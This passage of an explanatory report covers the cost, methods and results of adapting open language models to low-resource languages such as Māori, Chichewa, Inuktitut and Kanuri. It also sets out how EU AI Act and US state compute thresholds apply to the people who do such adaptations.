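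With the dictionary and sentence pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 chrF on the everyday sentences and 24.3 on the humanitarian ones. Giving it the whole grammar lowered both scores slightly. The model scored 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri language course, so sentence difficulty probably explains much of the difference from Kalamang.

Native speakers then compared the model's translations with other native speakers' translations, without being told which was which. On a scale where 100 means people could not tell them apart, the model scored between 7 and 15 for fluency. It scored between 21 and 35 for accuracy, based on how much of the meaning remained when a speaker translated the text back into English. In one case, advice to keep away from a person shouting in public came back as advice about someone who investigates where meetings take place.

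A linguist with the same materials and no prior knowledge of Kanuri scored 12 for fluency and 27 for accuracy, about the same as the model. Better reasoning may therefore not be enough, since the materials may lack much of what a translator needs. Someone using this method to translate health advice would need a bilingual speaker to check every sentence.

### Translating through English

For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, Zamir and colleagues built translators and left the language model unchanged. One translator puts a question into English, an existing model answers it, and a second translator puts the answer into Inuktitut. This lets speakers use the strongest models available and benefit whenever those models improve. But a mistranslated question can lead to a wrong answer, and translating the answer back can add more errors.

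The two translators are small, with about 70 million parameters each, judging by their layer sizes. Their main training text was 1.3 million sentence pairs from the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature. The territory's government also supplied about 30,000 pairs from news articles and children's books.

Zamir and colleagues created more pairs by back-translation. To train the English-to-Inuktitut translator, they machine-translated 70,000 Inuktitut web sentences into English, then used the English versions as inputs and the original sentences as the correct outputs. Some of the English inputs are bad, but the translator learns to write from real Inuktitut.

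| System | Inuktitut to English (BLEU) | English to Inuktitut (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with five examples | 14.80 | 5.55 |
| Azure Translator | 29.16 | 11.94 |
| Zamir and colleagues' translators | 32.80 | 16.25 |

The new system beat Microsoft's commercial translator by about 4 points in each direction. Some of that lead may come from testing it on the same kinds of text it was trained on. When translating news into English, it was only half a point ahead.

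Zamir and colleagues then gave three OpenAI models a professionally translated Inuktitut version of a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects. The models were less than half as accurate in Inuktitut as in English. Translating the questions into English beforehand raised accuracy by 14.6 points for GPT-4o, 14.4 for GPT-4.1 and 11.5 for GPT-5, but all three still scored lower than they had on the English exam.

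The exam didn't test translation back into Inuktitut, because the models only had to choose an option. An ordinary conversation would also need that step, which is the weaker of the two translation directions. The result shows that the system helps a model understand questions, but not that an Inuktitut speaker would get a readable answer.

Inuktitut also has more text than its place in the lowest tier suggests, because the tiers count only web text, which leaves out most of the legislature's proceedings. Even at four words per sentence, the 1.3 million sentences in those proceedings would exceed 5 million words. Most languages with so little web text have neither a parliament that publishes in them nor a commercial translator.

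### Starting from speech

Many languages with little text have plenty of speakers, so recordings may be easier to collect than documents. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes open models from Meta that transcribe speech in more than 1,600 languages. One version can transcribe a language it was not trained on if the user supplies a few transcribed recordings.

Meta trained this version on groups of recordings, with each group in one language. The model received the transcripts of all but one recording and had to produce the missing transcript. After training on many languages, it can do the same in a new language without any change to its weights. The choice of examples can affect accuracy, so the researchers also developed a way to find recordings that resemble the one to transcribe.

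Meta says a "handful" of examples gives usable transcripts, though not yet as good as those from fully trained systems. Using so few examples is possible because of extensive earlier training. The largest model had processed 4.3 million hours of speech before learning to transcribe.

More recordings make a large difference. The Decoder reports that 95% of languages with at least ten hours of training audio had a character error rate of 10% or less, compared with only 36% of languages with less audio. This rate is the number of characters that someone would have to add, remove or replace, as a share of the correct text. When Meta commissioned recordings, it aimed for ten hours per language, with one hour from each of ten speakers.

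The language also needs an established writing system. On that basis, VentureBeat estimates that the method could extend to more than 5,400 languages, which would still leave out well over a thousand. Even where a writing system exists, transcribers can be hard to find. Some of Meta's speakers were not comfortable writing their own language, so typists transcribed for them or digitised handwritten notes. Half of the serious transcript errors that Meta's checkers found were mismatches between the recording and the text.

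Transcribed speech could supply text for the other methods, and Zamir and colleagues suggest combining speech recognition with their approach. At 150 words a minute, ten hours of speech yields about 90,000 words, and reaching 5 million would take around 550 hours. Fluent speakers would probably need to correct the transcripts before anyone trained a model on them, because they would contain mistakes. With a character error rate of 10%, up to four in ten five-letter words would have at least one wrong letter if the errors fell at random.

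## How much compute and money does it take, and is it cheaper than starting from scratch?

Renting the chips to train a 12-billion-parameter model on Māori text costs roughly $450 at late-2026 prices. Larger adaptations cost thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, and preparing the text and paying staff can easily cost more than the chips. Adapting an open model is far cheaper than training a comparable one from scratch, because the open model's developer has already paid for most of the training. The main exceptions are languages with well over 100 billion tokens of text and models that need to know the local culture, since learning it may take as much target-language training as starting from scratch would.

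### One run in full

The largest Māori model that Zamir and colleagues trained has 12 billion parameters. It went through 745 million tokens four times, so it processed 2.98 billion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

6 × 12 billion × 2.98 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a widely rented AI chip, can perform at most about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the number format most training uses. Real runs reach only part of that speed because the chip spends much of its time moving data. At 40% of the maximum, the run takes about 540,000 seconds, or 150 hours.

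An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), so the run would cost about $440. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction rate of $2.74 and a median advertised rate of $3.53, which put the cost between $410 and $530. Rental prices are unsettled. The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, became 15% more expensive in one week of November, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply.

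A single H100 couldn't do this job because it has only 80 GB of memory. Updating every weight typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, which covers the weight and the values the training software stores with it. For this model, that comes to 192 GB. Eight H100s would have enough memory and finish in about 19 hours, for roughly the same total rental cost.

Instruction tuning adds to the cost. Zamir and colleagues trained on their Chichewa tuning set of 439 million tokens twice. For a 12-billion-parameter model, this takes 44 hours and costs $130.

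The 40% figure is optimistic for a small team. In *OpenSeal*, Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) started with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, and trained it further on 34.7 billion tokens covering ten languages used in Southeast Asia. This took 180 hours on eight H200s, which have the same maximum speed as H100s. The rule gives about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the chips ran at 28% of their maximum speed. At that rate, the Māori run would take 210 hours and cost about $630.

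Larger projects don't necessarily use their chips more efficiently. SEA-LION v3.5 is a pair of Southeast Asian models, each trained on 200 billion tokens using 64 H200s. Training took six days for the 8-billion-parameter model and ten for the 9-billion one, which implies 29% and 20% of the chips' maximum throughput, or somewhat more if those times include instruction tuning. The Slovene GaMS3 used 140,000 GPU hours on older chips, more than six times what we would predict assuming 40% of maximum throughput, though that total may include trial runs.

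### The same sum for other adaptations

The table applies the same assumptions (40% of maximum speed and $2.95 an hour) to other adaptations. Token counts include repeats and replay. The last row is a hypothetical run that shows what adapting a much larger model would cost.

| Language and base model | Tokens processed | FLOP | H100 hours | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama 2 7B | 200 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | $17 |
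| Chichewa, Gemma 3 4B | 1.7 billion | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 29 | $86 |
| Māori, Gemma 3 12B | 3 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 150 | $440 |
| Portuguese (selected text), Llama 2 7B | 20 billion | 8.4 × 10²⁰ | 590 | $1,700 |
| Ten Southeast Asian languages, OLMo 2 7B | 34.7 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1,020 | $3,000 |
| Arabic, Llama 2 70B | 4 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1,180 | $3,500 |
| Estonian, Llama 3.1 8B | 48 billion | 2.3 × 10²¹ | 1,620 | $4,800 |
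| Portuguese (unselected text), Llama 2 7B | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 2,950 | $8,700 |
| Slovene, Gemma 3 12B | 134 billion | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 6,800 | $20,000 |
| Any language, a 70-billion-parameter model | 100 billion | 4.2 × 10²² | 29,500 | $87,000 |

Two teams published their own cost estimates. Almeida and colleagues estimated that their Portuguese runs cost about 7,000 and 1,400, apparently in US dollars, slightly below the table's figures. They trained on a Google chip that is no longer sold and used the price of a newer one. Nguyen and colleagues estimated just under $12,000 for theirs, four times the table's figure. Their chips ran below 40% of maximum speed, and they used a large cloud company's list price. At the November price of $6.88 an hour for an H200, their 1,440 chip-hours would cost $9,900, or about $1,000 per language.

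### What a $10,000 run can achieve

Nguyen and colleagues' model, OpenSeal, translates about as well as models trained with far more compute. Three quarters of its training mixture was parallel text, and the rest was English replay. The parallel text consisted of 404 million sentence pairs, or 26 billion tokens, mostly from an existing public collection. The table compares OpenSeal with the same base model trained on monolingual text, and with two models that started from multilingual bases. Translation scores are in BLEU, and XCOPA is a cause-and-effect test where guessing scores 50%.

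| Model | Training tokens | From English | Into English | XCOPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSeal 7B | 34.7 billion | 31.1 | 38.0 | 70.2 |
| Same base, monolingual text | 34.7 billion | 24.2 | 30.2 | 70.3 |
| SEA-LION v3.5 8B | 200 billion | 25.4 | 32.0 | 70.4 |
| Sailor 2 8B | 500 billion | 31.1 | 36.4 | 74.5 |

By the same rule, Sailor 2's continued pretraining took about 16 times as much compute as OpenSeal's. But OpenSeal was trained on parallel text, English sentences next to their translations, so it was in effect trained for the translation test. On XCOPA, parallel text gave no advantage over monolingual text.

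In another experiment with a similar result, Nguyen and colleagues kept the English sentences but replaced their translations with unrelated text in the same languages. The score for translating from English fell from 31 to 22, while scores on XCOPA and on XNLI, the inference test, did not change significantly. Parallel text therefore looks like a cheap way to improve translation, but there is less evidence that it improves anything else.

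OpenSeal was also weaker than Sailor 2 in the languages with the least text. It scored 9 when translating into Burmese and 16 into Lao, while Sailor 2 scored 16 and 23. OpenSeal has had no instruction tuning, so turning it into a chat model would add to the cost.

### What the chip rental leaves out

For the Māori model, machine-translated text probably cost far more than the training run. Azure Translator produced a third of the mixture, about 248 million tokens. Commercial translation services charge by the character. Assuming three characters per token and $10 per million characters, the translation would cost about $7,500, or 17 times the cost of renting hardware for the training run. Zamir and colleagues work for Microsoft, which owns Azure, so they may have paid much less.

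Rewriting the text with a large language model, including the English pages before translation, meant generating between 500 and 750 million tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, that would cost another $5,000 to $7,500.

A project with little money could skip most of this, since unedited web text alone produced most of the gain in Chichewa. Machine translation also helped, but free translators may not be good enough to replace a commercial one. Zamir and colleagues compared translators by translating English sentences into Chichewa and back, then measuring how closely the result matched the original. Azure scored 45 BLEU and Google Translate 42, while the open models scored 23 (MADLAD-400) and 18 (NLLB).

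Trial runs can also cost more than the final one. Nguyen and colleagues first trained five 1-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, each taking about 11 hours on eight chips. They then trained two more 7-billion-parameter models for comparison. If each of those took as long as OpenSeal, which used 1,440 chip-hours, all eight models together used about 4,800, worth $33,000 at the November price. Someone who copies a published recipe can avoid many of these runs, but a new language or base model usually requires a few.

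Evaluation needs human work as well as compute. Zamir and colleagues paid for professional translations of an exam into Chichewa, Māori and Inuktitut, and they describe building new parallel test sets for every language as prohibitively expensive. They also tested merged models while varying the share of the weight given to the adapted model. Chichewa scores were highest at 70%, English scores at 30%, and the average of the two at 60%. Each setting requires another round of tests but no more training.

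Staff time is probably the largest expense of a small adaptation. Even a few days of an engineer's pay would exceed the $440 for renting chips, and someone has to collect and clean the text, fix failed runs and find speakers to check the output. Cheaper chips would therefore lower the total cost of adding a small language only a little. A shared recipe or an existing clean corpus would save more.

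### When is training from scratch the better choice?

Training a model as capable as OLMo 2 from scratch would cost far more than adapting the existing one. The version that Nguyen and colleagues adapted had been trained on four trillion tokens. By the same rule, that training took 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, about 115 times as much compute as adding the ten languages, and would cost roughly $350,000 at the table's rate.

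A fairer comparison is with a model trained from scratch on the target language alone. Longpre and colleagues tested this with 2-billion-parameter models in eight languages. For each language, they trained one model from random weights and another from a multilingual checkpoint, the saved weights of a model they had trained on about 420 languages. They then compared the two models' loss on held-out text after equal amounts of training on the target language.

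The adapted model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. Training on that many tokens takes 1.7 to 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about $3,600 to $7,000 in rented compute. Adapting is better only with less compute than that. These figures exclude the cost of training the original checkpoint, which someone who downloads it doesn't pay.

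Longpre and colleagues also estimated how the crossover changes with model size. They give the formula as a power law, but the paper prints two different constants for it. The one that agrees with their results is

C ≈ 1,113,708 × N^1.65

where N is the number of parameters and C is the compute, in FLOP, at which training from scratch becomes better. For 2 billion parameters this gives 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing by 6N turns that into about 206 billion tokens, within the observed range. The other constant, 10,283,128, gives 1.9 trillion tokens, far outside it.

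Because the exponent is 1.65, doubling model size roughly triples the compute at the crossover and raises the number of tokens by more than half. The formula puts the crossover at about 470 billion tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model. For 12 billion parameters, the size of the largest Māori model, it gives 660 billion tokens, more than 200 times as many as that model processed.

Few languages have enough text for this to be a real choice. The Southeast Asian collection that Nguyen and colleagues used for their monolingual comparison has 0.8 billion tokens of Burmese, 2.1 billion of Lao and 90 billion of Vietnamese. Even Vietnamese falls short of 144 billion. A developer could repeat the text, but each further pass is less useful, and the formula doesn't account for that.

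The exact crossover also depends on the checkpoint. Longpre and colleagues used one trained on one trillion tokens, according to their appendix. (The main text says one billion, which would be implausibly little.) About 5% of the training data was English, and each of the other languages they tested made up 1.4%, or about 14 billion tokens. A stronger checkpoint would probably delay the crossover, while one trained on less of the target language might make it come sooner. The researchers don't explain why the adapted model falls behind, which makes it harder to predict the crossover for a different checkpoint.

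Also, loss measures only how well a model predicts text. A model trained only on Vietnamese might predict Vietnamese text slightly better than an adapted one but be much worse at mathematics or programming, because it has seen far less about either. Someone who wants a general assistant therefore has a reason to adapt an open model even beyond the crossover.

### Is there a discount on cultural knowledge?

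Japanese is a good language for testing whether adaptation saves anything, because it has several models adapted from foreign ones, several trained from scratch on large amounts of Japanese, and tests of local knowledge. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) compares the two groups and concludes that adaptation has no cost advantage over training from scratch, even for improving cultural knowledge.

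The table gives their scores on Japanese translations of two tests, one of school mathematics (MGSM) and one of academic and professional subjects (MMLU-ProX). The last column is the average score on three tests of knowledge about Japan. Each adapted model appears below the model it started from.

| Model | Mathematics | Subjects | Japanese culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53 | 29 | 43 |
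| → Swallow 8B | 60 | 36 | 70 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82 | 51 | 56 |
| → Bakeneko 32B | 84 | 65 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 76 | 61 | 54 |
| → ABEJA 32B | 33 | 58 | 68 |
| → ELYZA 32B | 69 | 63 | 62 |
| Sarashina2.2 3B (from scratch) | 60 | 30 | 67 |
| LLM-jp-3.1 13B (from scratch) | 66 | 29 | 67 |

Model size helped much less with culture than with the other subjects. Sarashina, with 3 billion parameters, beat the unadapted 32-billion-parameter Qwen models by at least 11 points on culture, but scored far lower on the subject exam. Adaptation raised the culture score of every model except Bakeneko. The effect of adaptation on the other tests was mixed, and ABEJA's mathematics score fell by more than half.

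Takase and Honda then compared scores with training compute, measured as parameters multiplied by tokens. They included more sizes of Qwen2.5, Sarashina and LLM-jp in this comparison. Scores on mathematics and general subjects rose with the logarithm of total compute, regardless of the language of the training text, which means each tenfold increase in compute added about the same number of points. Culture scores rose with the logarithm of compute spent on Japanese text.

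The culture graph shows that adapted models did about as well as models trained from scratch on the same amount of Japanese. Their earlier training in English gave them no visible head start on facts about Japan.

The lines fit loosely, with total compute explaining 60% of the variation in the mathematics and general scores (R² = 0.60) and Japanese compute explaining 57% of the variation in culture scores. Some scatter is unavoidable because different companies built these models with different text and instruction tuning. Adapting an existing model could take slightly less compute than training from scratch, and the scatter could make that difference impossible to see.

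The amount of Japanese training is an estimate, because most developers don't publish the languages in their data. Takase and Honda had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and assumed that the share in Japanese matched the share in its training text. For Llama 2, whose developers did publish the figures, this method ranked languages in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. But the estimated shares could still be inaccurate, particularly for a language that makes up only 1% or 2% of the text. The study also covers only Japanese and doesn't include mixture-of-experts models or any model above 32 billion parameters.

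The content of the text matters as well as the number of tokens. On a group of tasks about Brazil, Almeida and colleagues' model scored 36 after 100 billion tokens of unselected Portuguese, but 40 after 20 billion tokens of selected text. The selected pages may have contained more of the facts the tasks tested.

### Why both findings can be true

Longpre and colleagues measured how well a model predicts ordinary text, and Takase and Honda measured whether it can recall particular facts. A model can learn much of what helps with prediction from English or other languages, such as how an argument develops or what kind of word is likely to follow. But English text contains relatively little about Japanese television presenters or local festivals. Most writing about them is in Japanese, so a model has to learn those facts mostly from Japanese text.

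An open model can already be good at mathematics in a language with far less text than English. Takase and Honda found that the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 solved 96% of school mathematics problems in English and 84% in Swahili. A developer who adapts such a model pays nothing for that ability, though careless training can damage it.

Suppose two developers each train a 7-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens of Japanese, one starting from an open model and the other from random weights. Each spends about $1,700 on chip time. If both studies are right, the adapted model will predict Japanese text better and be far better at mathematics, but the two models may know about the same amount about Japan. So adaptation can be a better use of the money even if it doesn't make cultural knowledge cheaper to add.

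When very little text is available, adaptation should be the cheaper way to add even cultural knowledge. A model has to be able to interpret questions before it can answer any about culture, and the BLOOM model trained on Russian from random weights apparently couldn't. Takase and Honda's line describes models that had already learned Japanese well enough to answer. It is weak evidence about Māori or Chichewa, where poor language ability would probably limit a model trained from scratch before a lack of cultural knowledge did.

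A model can learn vocabulary and school science from the translated English pages that made up half of the Māori text, but those pages probably contain little about Māori history or customs. A small-language project that wants its model to cover such topics should spend its money on finding or commissioning original writing.

### Can it help to enlarge the model first?

Enlarging a small model before teaching it a new language can produce a better result from the same text, but it takes more compute. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues tested this in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (2025, first titled *Grow Up and Merge*) on 12 languages, from Swedish with 64 billion tokens to Northern Sámi with 75 million. They started from an English model with 180 million parameters and doubled its width, the length of the lists of numbers that pass between its layers.

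Their method copies each weight matrix W four times, at half strength:

W′ = [ W/2  W/2 ; W/2  W/2 ]

The semicolon separates the two rows of blocks. Each layer's input also doubles, from x to two copies of x. Each half of the output is then (W/2)x + (W/2)x = Wx, which is what the small layer produced. The enlarged model therefore starts with all the small model's abilities. A little random noise makes the copies slightly different, so further training can teach them different things. Most matrices become four times as large, but the embedding table only doubles, which brings the total to 572 million parameters.

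The researchers compared three ways of adding a language: training the small model on it directly, enlarging the model first, and enlarging the model and training it further on English before switching to the new language. The small model had the same extra English training, so all three were trained on the same text. The tests measured how well the models predicted text and whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

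With the same text, the third method was generally the best. Its advantage over immediate adaptation was clearest in some of the smallest languages, including Northern Sámi, Shona and Zulu. These languages had too little text to train the extra weights in a newly enlarged model, which sometimes did worse than the small model. English text is plentiful and can provide part of that training.

With the same compute, the small model did better at first because it needed less compute per token. The enlarged models caught up only in languages with a lot of text. In those languages, skipping the English stage and enlarging the model directly on the new language was more efficient. Skipping that stage was also more efficient for a model trained on all 12 languages together, saving about 10²⁰ FLOP, or roughly $200 in compute rental, with almost no loss in quality.

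Model size made little difference to the grammar scores and mattered most for predicting whole paragraphs. In most of the languages, the specialised models also matched or beat much larger general models, including 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. But Glocker and colleagues tried only two sizes, and these tests don't show whether models this small can answer questions or follow instructions.

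Someone adapting an open model can usually just download a larger one, which its developer has already paid to train. Enlarging a model makes more sense when the best base model for a language has no larger version, or when a developer wants to add capacity without overwriting what the model has learned. Sailor 2's developers did this at a more practical scale, expanding Qwen 2.5 from 7 billion to 8 billion parameters so that it would lose less of its English and Chinese. The extra weights make every later use of the model more expensive, so if the model is popular, the added running cost could soon exceed any savings from training.

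## Do compute thresholds catch this kind of work?

Compute thresholds miss almost all of this work. In the EU, someone who further trains an existing model normally takes on a model developer's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Māori run used about 0.025% of the original compute. American state laws set even higher thresholds.

### The EU's two thresholds

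The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. The act loosely defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore use training compute as an indicator. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

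The 10²³ FLOP threshold has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech doesn't count even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually versatile model can count below the threshold.

Providers must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of open-source models can skip the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

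The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm of a kind specific to the most advanced models. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft, even if the model is released as open source.

Google's technical report on Gemma 3 gives 12 trillion training tokens for the 12-billion-parameter version and 4 trillion for the 4-billion one. By the usual rule, training took 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP for the larger model, well above the first threshold and far below the second, and 9.6 × 10²² FLOP for the smaller. The guidelines allow estimates a 30% margin of error, so the smaller model could fall on either side of the first threshold.

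The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means.

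### When does an adapter become a provider?

Under the guidelines, someone who changes another party's general-purpose model is a downstream modifier. They become a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The sign of such a change is that it used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

For a model that keeps its size, the number of parameters cancels out. If N is the number of parameters, the modifier crosses the line when

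6 × N × new tokens > ⅓ × 6 × N × original tokens

which simplifies to

new tokens > original tokens ÷ 3

Someone adapting the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 can therefore train it on 4 trillion tokens before reaching the limit. That would cost about $600,000 at the rental prices used for the other runs.

The table applies the rule to adaptations whose costs appear above, using the original token counts that the base models' developers have published.

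| Language and base model | Original tokens | New tokens | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Māori, Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 3 billion | 0.025% |
| Chichewa, Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 1.7 billion | 0.04% |
| Arabic, Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion | 4 billion | 0.2% |
| Estonian, Llama 3.1 8B | About 15 trillion | 48 billion | 0.3% |
| Ten Southeast Asian languages, OLMo 2 7B | 4 trillion | 34.7 billion | 0.9% |
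| Slovene, Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | 134 billion | 1.1% |
| Portuguese (unselected text), Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 100 billion | 5% |

Even the Portuguese run would have needed almost seven times as much training to reach the one-third threshold. It comes closest mainly because Llama 2 is an old model that Meta trained on comparatively little text. Newer base models have usually been trained on more tokens, so they can be trained further before reaching the threshold. One of the guidelines' examples is a 600-million-parameter model trained on 36 trillion tokens, which someone could train on another 12 trillion before reaching it.

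Few languages have nearly that much text. Repeated text also counts towards the limit, so under the guidelines 164 passes over 61 billion tokens count as about 10 trillion. But a project that repeated its text often enough to reach the limit would waste most of its compute. For the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the limit is six times the amount of training at which, by Longpre and colleagues' formula, training from scratch becomes the better choice.

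LoRA needs about a third less compute per token than full fine-tuning, so a modifier who uses it can train on half as many tokens as the original model did before reaching the limit, rather than a third. Enlarging the model lowers this allowance because each token then takes more compute. A modifier who roughly tripled the number of parameters, as Glocker and colleagues did, would reach the limit after about a tenth of the original tokens.

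The European Commission says in published answers that those who modify a model become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Those who do must document only their changes and the new training data, and their copyright policy and training summary cover only the new data. If the base model counts as posing systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the safety duties.

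### When nobody knows the original figure

The one-third rule depends on the original model's training compute, which the adapter may not know. The act requires providers to record this figure only in documentation for authorities, and it exempts most open-source models even from that. An adapter can often estimate the figure well from published parameter and token counts, but not every developer publishes how many tokens it used.

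If whoever adapts the model cannot reasonably know or estimate the figure, the guidelines use a fixed one instead. It is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a third of 10²⁵) for a base model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP (a third of 10²³) for any other general-purpose model.

The lower fixed limit could catch a large but realistic language project. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is above that limit. If the adapter knew that the base model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same run would be 0.7% of the original compute, 50 times below the limit that would then apply. Whether the adapter has duties would therefore depend on whether the base model's developer had published the number of training tokens.

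The fixed limit also allows fewer training tokens for larger models, with about 790 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model, 460 billion for a 12-billion one and 79 billion for a 70-billion one. The guidelines justify the one-third rule partly as a way to treat models equally whatever their size, but the fixed limit used as a fallback does not do this. Developers adapting a model can avoid the fixed limit by choosing a base model with a published token count.

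### What counts as compute?

For an ordinary general-purpose model, the guidelines count only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights. This includes continued pretraining and instruction tuning, but not generating training text with another model or testing the result.

A broader measure of compute applies to deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. It includes the compute used to generate synthetic text, unless that text is publicly accessible. A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. The measure also includes the compute used to train any weights the developer merges into the model. It excludes failed experiments and the training of a larger "teacher" model when a smaller one learns from its outputs, a method called distillation.

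This distinction could matter for small languages, where generating the text may take as much computation as the training. GPT-5 generated up to about 750 million tokens for the Māori mixture. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size, but a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 200 billion FLOP per token, since generating text requires only the forward pass. For 750 million tokens, that is 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁰ for the training run. Together they would still be less than 0.05% of Gemma 3's original training compute.

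The exclusion matters more in principle, because a strong model can pass on some of its ability through the text it generates, and the ordinary measure doesn't count the compute used to generate that text.

### How the limits have moved

The Commission's first proposal would have covered several language projects. Its consultation draft of April 2025 treated 10²² FLOP as the sign of a general-purpose model and set the threshold for modifiers at a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original training run. Renting chips for that much compute would cost about $7,000 in late 2026.

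The Māori, Chichewa and Estonian runs would have stayed below that limit. Almeida and colleagues' Portuguese run on 100 billion tokens, at 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the Slovene run, at 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have crossed it. The act covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so the developers of these two models might not have had duties under it, but a company doing the same work probably would have.

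According to the final guidelines, the Commission raised the first number because its earlier examples included models that universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research. It later decided that these models were not typical of what the act should cover.

Calls for another change have focused on the 10²⁵ threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to a change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary from 30 July, still gives 10²³ as the sign of a general-purpose model. None of the main amendments it lists from that month changes a compute threshold in the act.

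Raising the 10²⁵ threshold would make little difference to language projects. Fewer base models would carry safety duties, and the fixed limit for adapting those that still did would rise. Lowering the 10²³ threshold would matter more, because it would also lower the fixed limit for adapting ordinary models.

### The American laws

California and New York regulate only models trained with far more compute. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The EU's rule for modifiers instead compares the later compute with the original.

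Adding the compute used for adaptation to the compute used for the original training makes no practical difference for the base models in the table, which are all well below 10²⁶. It could matter for an open model already above that threshold, because even the smallest adaptation would leave the total above it. The definition doesn't make clear whether whoever adapts such a model has then trained a frontier model. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a university or small company would face at most the lighter ones, such as publishing basic information about the model and reporting serious safety incidents.

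A language adaptation costing a few thousand dollars falls far below the limits in both versions of New York's RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models made by distilling one of these at a cost above $5 million. The governor signed the act in December 2025 on the basis that lawmakers would amend it to follow California's law more closely, with a start date of 1 January 2027.

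SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, had a rule specifically for fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spending more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original developer's model. Reaching the compute limit with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 71 trillion tokens, several times as much text as most of today's open models were originally trained on.

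### Is it right to leave these adapters out?

Much of the case for exempting small adaptation projects is practical. Writing a copyright policy and a training summary takes staff time, which could easily cost such a project more than its computing. Most of what these projects add is also not new. The adapted Gemma 3 still did much better in English than in Chichewa, so the training had mainly made existing abilities available to Chichewa speakers.

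The argument against exemption is that a small amount of compute can change a model a great deal. The Chichewa run used 0.04% of the original compute and doubled the model's score for translation from English. ElChat, the weight-merging method, more than tripled Llama 3.1 8B's score on Telugu mathematics problems.

The European Commission bases its limit on the expectation that a model modified with that much compute will have changed significantly. That may well be true, but a model modified with less compute may also have changed significantly. The guidelines partly allow for this, since they treat compute as only an indication and require each case to be assessed individually. The Commission could therefore decide that a modification that used little compute had changed a model enough to make the modifier a provider, though the developer of an adapter at 0.04% has little reason to expect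 that.

For language work, the exemption seems right as far as safety testing is concerned. Lowering the limit would not bring much more testing, because a modifier of an ordinary model would have to provide only documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary. The safety duties would follow only if the base model posed systemic risk. (Cheap training can also weaken a model's safeguards, a risk that its original developer has to consider before releasing the weights.)

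The exemption's clearer drawback is reduced transparency. The developer of an adapter below the limit doesn't have to publish a summary of the training text, so speakers of a small language may never learn whether their writing was used. Copyright law still applies, but it is hard to enforce without knowing what the developer copied. If legislators want to close that gap, a duty to disclose data sources would fit better than a lower compute limit, which would also impose the other duties.

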